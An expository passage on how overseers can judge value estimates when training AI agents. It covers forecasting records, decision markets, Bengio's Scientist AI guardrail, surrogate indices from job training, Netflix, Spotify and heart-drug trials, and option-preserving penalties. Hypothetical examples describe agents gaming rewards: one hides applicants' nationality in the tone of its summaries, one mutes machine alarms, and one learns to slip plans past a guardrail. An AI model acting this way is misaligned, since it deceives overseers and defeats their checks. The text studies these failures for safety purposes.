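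The study shows the limits of using a track record to judge longer-range forecasts. In 1997, specialists on nuclear proliferation gave a nuclear war within 25 years an average chance of 11%, and the other participants gave it 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. But for the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help us choose between them. And if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. We can't tell from 25 years without a nuclear war whether they judged the risk well or were lucky.

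*How feasible is long-range forecasting?* reviewed older forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from them, because the forecasts were often vague and rarely included a probability. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the review, adds that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for instance if a government stops collecting the relevant figures.

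Discussion doesn't reliably settle such questions either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters spend four months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group persuaded the other much.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

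AI systems can now answer forecasting questions in the large numbers that training would require. The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the rest from public data such as share prices.

The best language model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later reported that the gap had shrunk from 0.020 to 0.017, and the institute projected that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

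*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts from systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

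A second objection is that an entrant could match nearly all its rivals on the market questions by copying the current price, which an AI system can look up. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared entrants with the prices they had received. Of those with enough resolved questions by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

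Live contests avoid the outdated comparison. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such tournament successes as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests, even though its author works with an AI forecasting company.

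Metaculus also compares AI systems with a selected group of professionals, who kept their lead for longer. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals led the bots by 11.3 points on Metaculus's scale in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Together, the results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as very good human forecasters, but they have not been shown to be clearly better than the best.

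All of this evidence comes from short-range questions. The Metaculus Cup lasts a season, and ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after the system submits its forecasts. AI systems will also answer long-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its reasons were sensible, but nobody can score the forecast for 14 years. Even then it may be impossible to score because, as the system noted, the country doesn't routinely count colds.

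One way to test long-term forecasts without waiting for the outcomes is to train a model only on old documents and ask it about events that have since happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls something like this the dream experiment for long-term forecasts. It would work only if the model had seen no later information, and *AI forecasting in 2026* describes existing claims from such backtests as unreliable because of leaks.

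Errors on related questions can also go in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts it consulted see this as one large correlated failure, which even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes have. Even if they are right, an overseer whose value estimates all depend on the same mistaken assumption could still find them all wrong at once.

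### Consistency between related forecasts

Some forecasting errors can be detected long before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a treaty will still be in force in 2060 and a 60% chance that it won't, the two probabilities add up to 120%, so at least one must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and others, uses this idea to build a set of tests for AI systems. Four of them are below, where $F$ is the forecaster's probability.

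| Relation between the statements | Condition |
|---|---|
| P and its negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| P and Q mean the same | F(P) = F(Q) |
| P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| P, Q and their combinations | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |

Forecasts for different dates allow further checks. The chance that something happens by 2050 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2040. If a risk stays the same every year and the years are independent, a yearly chance $f$ grows over $T$ years to

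$$1-(1-f)^T$$

A risk of 1% a year compounds to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly figures gives 100% and averaging them gives 1%, both of which are wrong.

Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to predict each forecaster's 10-year and 25-year answers from their 5-year answer. The predictions were off by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for simple addition. Most people whose 5-year answer was at least 10% raised it less for the longer periods than the formula predicted. They may have made a mistake, or they may have expected the risk to fall over time, so a departure from the formula is weaker evidence of error than a violation of the conditions in the table.

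We would like to know whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists were more consistent and more accurate than the others. However, in their regression, the difference in consistency was small enough to be due to chance.

Passing the consistency tests is very little evidence by itself that a forecaster is accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies all four conditions in the table. She would fail a test on conditional probabilities, which requires F(P) × F(Q given P) to equal F(P and Q), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But no set of such tests can detect a forecaster whose beliefs are coherent but completely false. For example, someone who is certain that muting alarms repairs machines can make forecasts that are all consistent with that belief. Consistency tests can therefore rule out an estimate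 for 2060, but an estimate that passes them still needs other evidence.

### Decision markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, so its price serves as a probability. A *decision market* has one such contract for each available action. The decision maker compares the prices and picks the action with the best predicted result, and traders in the other contracts get their money back. The economist Robin Hanson has long promoted such markets as a way to choose government policies.

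The prices are conditional probabilities, which can mislead even if every trader is honest and well informed. Suppose half of all faults are serious and half are mild. A repair halves the chance of a breakdown in both cases, from 80% to 40% for serious faults and from 10% to 5% for mild ones. An engineer who can tell them apart repairs 90% of the serious faults and 10% of the mild ones. The traders know her habits but can't tell whether a given fault is serious or mild.

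| | If repaired | If left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown, serious fault | 40% | 80% |
| Breakdown, mild fault | 5% | 10% |
| Market price of a breakdown | 36.5% | 17% |
| Actual effect on an average fault | 22.5% | 45% |

The market prices correctly predict what will follow each decision, but they make repairs look dangerous because a repair is a sign that the fault was serious. Astral Codex Ten gives a political example. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad for reasons unrelated to the party.

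One fix is to ask about more circumstances. Separate contracts for serious and mild faults would show the correct figures, 40% against 80% and 5% against 10%. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for human traders but manageable for an AI forecaster. At least one company tries something like this, although Astral Codex Ten reports no known study of how well it works. The method fails if the list omits the circumstance that matters.

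Another fix is to choose the action by lottery for, say, 5% of faults and count only the trades on those faults. A repair then no longer reveals anything about the fault, and the prices become 22.5% and 45%. The other 95% of trades are void, so traders need stakes 20 times as large for the same expected profit. The decision maker also has to carry out whatever the lottery chooses, which is hardly acceptable for a dangerous or irreversible action.

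The engineer could instead publish everything she knows and commit to following the prices. Her choice would then carry no information that the traders lack. But traders would expect a refund on the action with the worse price, so they would have little reason to correct that price if it was too pessimistic.

Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute now uses Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's true effect and compare it with the forecast.

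### Markets as a source of approval

Even a market that overcame all of these problems and predicted the effect of each action perfectly could be a bad source of approval for an agent in training. Training can wait for a market's answer, but Farquhar and colleagues rank such delegation below the overseer's own judgement because it gives her a *principal-agent problem*, in which she depends on people who know more than she does and have different interests.

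Their example is a market in the loan experiment, where an agent hid applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. A contract in this market pays $1 if the agent's final decision earns the reward. With a neutral summary, the decision is right about 70% of the time, so the contract is worth about 70 cents. A trader who notices the code in a slanted summary buys the contract, knowing it is worth nearly $1. The price rises, so the overseer gives the slanted summary more approval, and training reinforces the code. The trader has told no lies, but he earns money by being right about the reward and would earn nothing extra by explaining the code.

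The MONA team later took the stricter view that approval should reward a plan only if a trusted human can understand how it would succeed. If an overseer instead uses a highly accurate predictor to see the future and then rates whether she likes the result, the incentive for multi-step hacks returns.

The overseer could open a second market on whether a thorough investigation would find a hack, and settle it by investigating a random sample of cases. Traders would then profit from spotting the code, and their trades would reveal it through the price. This would help only with hacks that an investigation can uncover, because traders would correctly predict that investigators will find nothing in the other cases.

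### A predictor without goals of its own

Traders keep quiet because they want to make money. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a judge that has no goals of its own. This system, called Scientist AI, explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. It can serve as a guardrail for an agent. When the agent suggests an action, Scientist AI estimates the risk of harm, and the action is blocked if the risk is too high.

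*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. Its training data must distinguish facts from claims. If a company writes that its product is safe, the data record that the company wrote this, and the predictor must estimate separately whether the product is safe. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions.

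Training must also be *consequence-invariant*. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of its released predictions must not influence which version training selects. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never rewards it for causing them.

The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. If abstaining carries a 0.1% risk and acting carries a 1% risk, acting makes the odds about ten times as high. If this ratio exceeds a set limit, the system withholds its output and can fall back on a safe alternative.

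Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. To use invented figures, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small but doesn't measure them in a trained system.

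The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging a hazard that the data contain too little information about, and questions designed to mislead the predictor. An agent that learns to get its plans past the guardrail would produce such questions. KataGo had no hidden goal of losing, but opponents still beat it by finding positions that it misjudged.

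Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, so either "it will fail" or "it will survive" could come true once the system announces it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts, and so between outcomes, to the program around the predictor. That program must follow explicit rules that people can audit, but someone still has to write good rules.

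A model's answers may also not reflect everything it has learned. The design tries to reduce this risk by having the system write its reasoning as statements and having the predictor estimate the probability of each one. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, since some of what a network has learned may never appear in words.

Critics also question using a guardrail to oversee an untrusted agent. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) notes that proponents themselves say the guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent, and asks why anyone would then still use the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* partly answers this by arguing that society may deploy powerful agents whether or not this is wise, and an extra line of defence would then be valuable. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the guardrail would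 guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

So far, the case for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper lists the requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but does not give a finished algorithm. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

Even a working version would not automatically solve the problem with the loan market. If the overseer asks whether a slanted summary will lead to a high score, the true answer is yes. A predictor without goals has no reason to hide the code, but the overseer still has to ask about it or notice it among the reasons the system gives.

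## Field trials: early measurements in place of distant outcomes

To estimate what an action will lead to in nine years, researchers can try it on a few thousand people and measure what has changed after eighteen months. The usefulness of this early result, called a surrogate, depends on how well it predicts the later one. Technology companies and medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades, and sometimes they kept measuring long enough to check those predictions.

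### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two data sets. The first, from an experiment, shows who received the treatment (say, a place in a smaller school class) and includes early measurements such as test scores, but the outcome the researchers care about is still years away. The second consists of older records on other people, with the same early measurements and the final outcome.

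From the records, the researchers learn the average outcome $Y$ of people with early measurements $s$ and background $x$. This average is the surrogate index:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated effect on the distant outcome. For example, suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in the records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The estimated effect on the chance of finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

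The index is a value function in which the early measurements serve as the next state. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) point out in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that the assumption that makes a surrogate valid resembles the Markov assumption in reinforcement learning.

The method needs three assumptions. The first is that the comparison in the experiment is fair, which random assignment ensures. The second is *surrogacy*, which means that once we know a person's early measurements and background, knowing whether she received the treatment does not improve our prediction of her outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this criterion for clinical trials in 1989. It fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that the measurements miss. It can also fail if a hidden factor influences both the measurements and the outcome, a problem that *The Proximal Surrogate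 Index* (2026) tries to correct.

The third assumption, *comparability*, is that the relation learned from the records still holds in the experiment. Every combination of measurements that occurs in the experiment must also occur in the records. Researchers can check the two data sets for missing combinations, but they can't detect other violations, because the data include nobody whose treatment and outcome are both known.

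### A surrogate with the wrong sign

A factory could test muted alarms in this way. Suppose half of its machines have a fault. In the records, a machine without the fault has a quiet first week and then runs for 350 days of the following year. A faulty machine sounds its alarm in the first week, someone repairs it, and it then runs for 250 days. The surrogate index therefore predicts 100 more running days for a machine with a quiet first week. The factory now mutes the alarms on a random half of its machines.

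| | Alarms on | Alarms muted |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a quiet first week | 50% | 100% |
| Running days predicted by the index | 300 | 350 |
| Actual running days | 300 | 250 |

The faulty machines with muted alarms run for only 150 days because nobody repairs them, which lowers the average for all muted machines to 250. The index predicts that muting will raise the average by 50 days, but muting lowers it by 50. Surrogacy fails because, among machines with a quiet first week, the muted ones run for 250 days on average and the others for 350. A larger trial would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

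Measuring vibration as well might help. If faulty machines vibrate, the records contain no machine that vibrates but stays quiet, so they provide no basis for predicting how long such a machine will run. A formula that adds up points for each measurement would still produce a number, but someone who looks for this gap would notice that muting creates a combination missing from the records.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Among people who saw informative advertisements, those who clicked were more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without interesting anyone in the product, so clicks alone overstate its value. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

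They also work out how large the error can be. If the treatment can change the outcome by at most $c$ among people with the same early measurements, and the other assumptions hold, the estimate from a randomized trial is off by at most $c$. Without a known limit on $c$ or on the outcome itself, the data don't rule out any value of the true effect.

Training an agent on an early measurement falls between rewarding it for approval and rewarding it entirely for eventual outcomes. An agent rewarded after the first week still has an incentive to mute the alarm, but no incentive to prepare anything that would benefit it only after that week.

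### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, participants were chosen at random, and researchers followed 4,405 participants and 1,040 nonparticipants for nine years. The program raised the average employment rate over those 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points.

The test was whether employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters could have predicted this figure. The records covered 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and the analysis ignored which of them had received training there. The table compares the index with a naive forecast that the average effect so far will last.

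| Quarters of data | Naive forecast | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the measured effect, while the naive forecast was nearly double the measured effect. The program's effect was large at first and then faded. The naive forecast could not account for the fading, but the records from the other counties showed how early employment was usually related to outcomes in later years.

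The match is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters used to predict it. Those quarters contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points. The six-quarter period was also chosen with hindsight, and someone who stopped after one or two quarters would have greatly underestimated the program's effect. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked in several studies, so that later researchers know in advance how long to measure.

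The researchers could also test the assumptions directly, since the nine-year outcomes were available. Surrogacy passed with six quarters of data: knowing who took part added only 0.4 points to the prediction, which could easily be chance. But comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early history, a gap too large to be chance. The estimate probably stayed accurate because a gap that affects participants and non-participants equally cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

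Without the assumptions, we can learn very little from the same six quarters. If surrogacy might fail in any way, the estimated effect could lie anywhere between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If comparability might fail instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points. The accuracy in Riverside is therefore good evidence for this index in similar job programs, but weaker evidence for surrogates in general.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

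Online platforms run thousands of randomized experiments a year, so they can check a surrogate against many past decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. In these A/B tests, randomly chosen users saw different versions of the product. For 1,098 altered versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict a measure's average over 63 days. The surrogates were earlier daily values of the same measure.

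They sorted each version's effect into clearly positive, clearly negative or unclear. The prediction from 14 days of data agreed with the direct result from 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the versions that the company would have launched based on the prediction, 79% also merited a launch based on the 63-day result. Using the prediction, the company would have launched 65% of the versions that merited a launch based on the 63-day result, and none that turned out clearly harmful.

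The 95% agreement should be compared with the roughly 79% that a rule always answering "unclear" would have achieved, since about 79% of the versions had no clear effect after 63 days. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The surrogate found no clear effect for about 86.5% of the versions, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of them, more than the 5% implied by 95% agreement. As in the job-training study, the longer average includes the early days.

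Whether 65% is good enough depends on how many more experiments the company can run with faster tests. A method that misses 35% of the good changes needs about 1.5 times as many experiments to find the same number. The researchers estimate that two-week tests let the company run up to four times as many. They conclude that the faster tests are probably worth it, assuming the additional ideas are as good as the earlier ones and the benefits add up.

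Netflix later used past tests to judge a new surrogate before adopting it. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how researchers estimated the total long-term gain from several launch rules, using 123 past tests similar to those they expected in future. The new measure did better than the old one, and the company had since computed it for 257 tests. This method gives a surrogate a track record on actual decisions, similar to a forecaster's record on resolved questions.

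A surrogate can also guide decisions about individual customers. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of promotional discounts, compared surrogate-index estimates with revenue after 18 months. From the second month on, the two were indistinguishable. Choosing whom to target by revenue over the first one to six months alone did not detectably beat the existing practice. So the early data were useful only after the researchers had learned how those data relate to later revenue.

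### When early and late effects differ

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their typical problem is to use a week of clicks, likes and visits to predict how a change in a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months. The experts largely agreed that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the measure they care about.

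Reversals do happen, mostly in a few kinds of change. Games that charge players more can earn more at first and then lose the players. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

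A long-range estimate is most valuable in these cases, because the early result points in the wrong direction. A high average rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that early results are reliable for an agent that looks for changes with large early gains. Its search may find far more reversals than engineers do when they test ordinary ideas.

The experts' evidence is also one-sided. Companies usually end an experiment early if it goes badly, so their long-running experiments cover few harmful changes. Sigerson and colleagues add that there is little public, systematic evidence on how effects develop over time, and that the participants rely partly on experience inside their companies.

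Even a surrogate with a good record can fail on a new kind of action. Participants generally thought that a surrogate learned from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on ranking. One participant described how a team could deliberately game a surrogate. If past data show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, the team could send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity as it did before.

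The experts preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from records of ordinary behaviour. People with a lot of free time use a platform more both this week and next year, so the records exaggerate how much an extra visit this week will increase later use. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the radio service Pandora, several methods based on ordinary records gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign. Few companies have enough long experiments to learn a surrogate from, but even a handful is enough to help check one. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

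### Listening habits at Spotify

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. Maystre and colleagues explain that this is hard to learn directly because one recommendation's effect on sixty days of listening is too small to distinguish from noise. They compare the task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health.

Their solution assumes that a recommendation's long-run effect comes mostly from helping the user form a habit with a particular show. An existing model predicts whether the user will listen today. A second model, the "stickiness" model, predicts how much the user will listen to that show in future, given their history with it. The value of a recommendation depends on the chance that the user listens and on how much listening would raise the stickiness prediction.

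A hypothetical example shows why the ranking changes. If a user has a 20% chance of trying one show and would then listen for 10 more minutes over two months, recommending it adds 2 minutes on average. If the user has only an 8% chance of trying another show but would then listen for 100 more minutes, recommending it adds 8 minutes on average. A system that maximizes immediate listening picks the first show. In practice, people often don't stay with the shows they are most likely to try.

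In one A/B test, the method increased listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the users it affected. A larger experiment also found improvements across the whole app, which makes it less likely that the new habits just replaced other listening.

The main comparison here is with recommendations optimized for the short term, so the result shouldn't be read as a simple model beating long-range reinforcement learning. Maystre and colleagues describe their method as a step of reinforcement learning. They estimate the value of changing one recommendation and then letting the existing system continue, and they choose the recommendation with the highest estimated value. If the estimates were exact, the new system would do at least as well as the existing one from every state, by the same argument that guarantees an agent trained with MONA a one-step improvement on an expert.

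In illustrative experiments on recorded behaviour, modelling listeners' habits with individual shows reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with more general methods without this structure. The saving comes from a surrogacy assumption that people can read and dispute. For example, if a recommendation makes someone tired of the whole app, a model that looks only at the recommended show won't capture that effect. The reward is also still listening time, which may not be what a listener would choose on reflection.

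### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

Medicine has the longest experience with surrogates, because waiting to see who survives can take years. Its best-known failure with them involved extra heartbeats. Heart attacks often damage the heart's electrical system, and the extra beats that follow can develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* recounts why drugs against these beats seemed to save lives. Each step of the reasoning was plausible, and the drugs did suppress the beats.

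The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the conclusion. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of the drugs, flecainide, in 1985, two years before the trial began. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that doctors randomly assigned 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats to flecainide, a related drug called encainide, or a placebo. An interim analysis in 1989 found higher mortality on both drugs, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. They continued with a third drug but stopped again in 1992 for the same reason.

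Extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart and, as with the muted alarm, removing the sign did not repair the damage. Patients on the drugs also had dangerous episodes about as often as patients on placebo but were more likely to die from them, an effect of the drugs that the surrogate did not measure.

The same warning appeared in an earlier, much smaller trial. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines this six-week, 95-patient study of lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats.

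| | Lorcainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe arrhythmias in week 6, among patients with a recording | 2 of 24 (8%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |
| Deaths by week 6 | 9 of 48 (19%) | 1 of 47 (2%) |

The original researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective drug against arrhythmias and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. But their surrogate covered only patients who were still alive and in the study, so a drug that killed the patients with the worst arrhythmias would look more effective. Evaluating an agent only on the tasks it finishes could introduce the same error.

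Doctors then arguably generalized too far in the other direction. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack and that few had received the procedures that now restore blood flow to the heart. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to other heart diseases and related drugs without data on them. A bad result, like a good one, should be applied elsewhere only when the cases are comparable.

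### Residual disease in myeloma

Doctors have a stronger reason to look for a surrogate for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Newly diagnosed patients now survive for a median of 7 to 10 years, so a trial that waits for survival results may end up comparing a new drug with a treatment that nobody uses any more. The older surrogate, whether the cancer shrinks, is no longer useful either, because more than 90% of newly diagnosed patients respond to recent treatments, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

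The newer candidate is *minimal residual disease* (MRD), the cancer cells that remain after treatment. A patient is MRD-negative if a test able to find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones finds none. In April 2024, an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously that trials could use MRD to support accelerated approval, which lets a drug reach patients before its long-term benefit is certain. The FDA's draft guideline *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (January 2026) explains how trials can do this.

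Patients who become MRD-negative live longer than those who don't, but that could be true even if clearing the last cancer cells did nothing, because patients with milder disease may both respond better and live longer. A stronger test of MRD as a substitute for survival is to compare many trials and check whether treatments that make more patients MRD-negative also extend life more. AJMC's *Myeloma Experience Paves the Way for MRD in Trial Design* (2026) reports haematologist Sonja Zweegman's view that the correlation across trials is moderate but encouraging.

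This correlation is with progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies. Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate for how long patients live, so it takes two predictions to get from a good MRD result to what most patients care about. According to Zweegman, regulators are more doubtful than doctors that the benefits of deciding by MRD outweigh the unknowns. She also expects some harms, such as infections and second cancers, to need longer follow-up.

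Because of this uncertainty, the FDA's draft uses the surrogate only for a provisional decision. It recommends randomized trials that continue after the MRD result to test whether the drug delays progression in the same patients, and it asks companies to keep monitoring survival. It also limits where the surrogate applies. There isn't enough evidence to use it for maintenance treatment or early forms of the disease, and the analyses behind the committee's vote did not include therapies that use modified immune cells.

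An overseer could treat value estimates for an AI agent in the same way. She could approve a limited trial based on an early measurement, keep measuring the later outcome, and withdraw approval if the two diverge. This works only if any harm can still be reversed when the later results arrive.

### Keeping options open

All these surrogates work only if someone can name the distant outcome. Another proposal is to measure how many goals remain achievable, since people may not yet know what they will want. Researchers have so far tested this idea mainly in simple simulated environments and on programming tasks.

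Turner and others introduced the best-known version, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent learns for each the value $Q_i(s,a)$ it could still achieve after an action. An action's penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, $a_0$. In one common form, with positive rewards, the agent maximizes

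$$R(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

where $R$ is the measured reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the maintenance agent has three auxiliary goals, each with an attainable value of 10, and two of them need the machine. Scrapping the machine would end the alarm forever and earn 3 points, but it would reduce two of the three values to zero. The change is 20 out of 30, and with λ = 6 the penalty is 4, so the agent leaves the machine alone.

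The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals led to cautious but effective behaviour in small gridworlds. This makes sense for destructive actions, because an irreversible loss usually interferes with many different goals.

The penalty would do little about the muted alarm, though, because it protects against sudden, irreversible side effects better than against slow neglect. After muting the alarm, the agent could still turn it back on and repair the machine the next day, so almost every goal remains as achievable as if the agent had done nothing. And because the penalty compares each action with inaction, the agent isn't penalized for letting the fault get worse.

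It also penalizes increases in the attainable values. This discourages an agent from gathering power that would be useful for many goals, but it can also discourage helpful improvements. The penalty has no effect if λ is too low, and the agent does nothing if λ is too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use, and allows any scoring functions in place of the $Q_i$. The method has a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but the guarantee can cover only outcomes that someone has defined as undesirable and can detect.

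Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could still do, which is only a rough guide to what people could do. *Empowerment* can measure people's options directly. In its usual definition, it is the largest amount of information that a person's actions $A$ can carry about the resulting state $S'$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\,S' \mid s)$$

If someone has eight buttons that each reliably open a different door, her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If all eight open the same door, her empowerment is zero.

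*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant based on a large language model. It starts from the premise that human values can change and are hard to write down as a reward, and that optimizing an imperfect version may lead to manipulation. The method uses the language model's uncertainty about what comes next to find the points where a programmer has a real decision to make. The assistant writes code up to the next such point. For example, it might write the predictable lines that open a data file, then stop so the programmer can decide how to handle missing entries. The training signal comes from the language model itself, so nobody has to rate the suggestions.

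Such an assistant has less reason to steer people toward a particular result than one that maximizes their ratings. But the number of options is still a surrogate for how well someone's life goes, and this surrogate can fail too. An assistant may leave every option open and still lead a user to choose badly by flattering him. He may also prefer to hand over a tedious decision, and then another option doesn't help him.

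A more basic objection is that giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Suppose two people share a workshop and each can carry out four projects. An assistant then installs a lock for one of them. That person can now carry out eight projects, and the other only two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First person's projects | 4 (2 bits) | 8 (3 bits) |
| Second person's projects | 4 (2 bits) | 2 (1 bit) |
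| Total number of projects | 8 | 10 |
| Total empowerment | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Empowerment of the worse-off person | 2 bits | 1 bit |

An assistant installs the lock if it serves only the first person or maximizes the total number of projects. It is indifferent if it adds up empowerment, and it refuses if it protects the worse-off person. We can't determine which of these rules is right by measuring options, so someone has to make that moral choice before the assistant is trained.

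## Tests for deciding which estimate to trust

People who call an estimate trustworthy may mean that it is accurate, that it stays accurate when an agent optimizes against it, that they can check it before the agent acts, or that they understand it. An overseer can test for all four, but some tests take more effort than others, and an estimate sometimes passes one test and fails another.

### Judging a new policy from old records

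Checking a value estimate by letting the agent act on it is risky when nobody trusts the agent yet. *Off-policy evaluation* instead uses records of an old policy to evaluate a new one.

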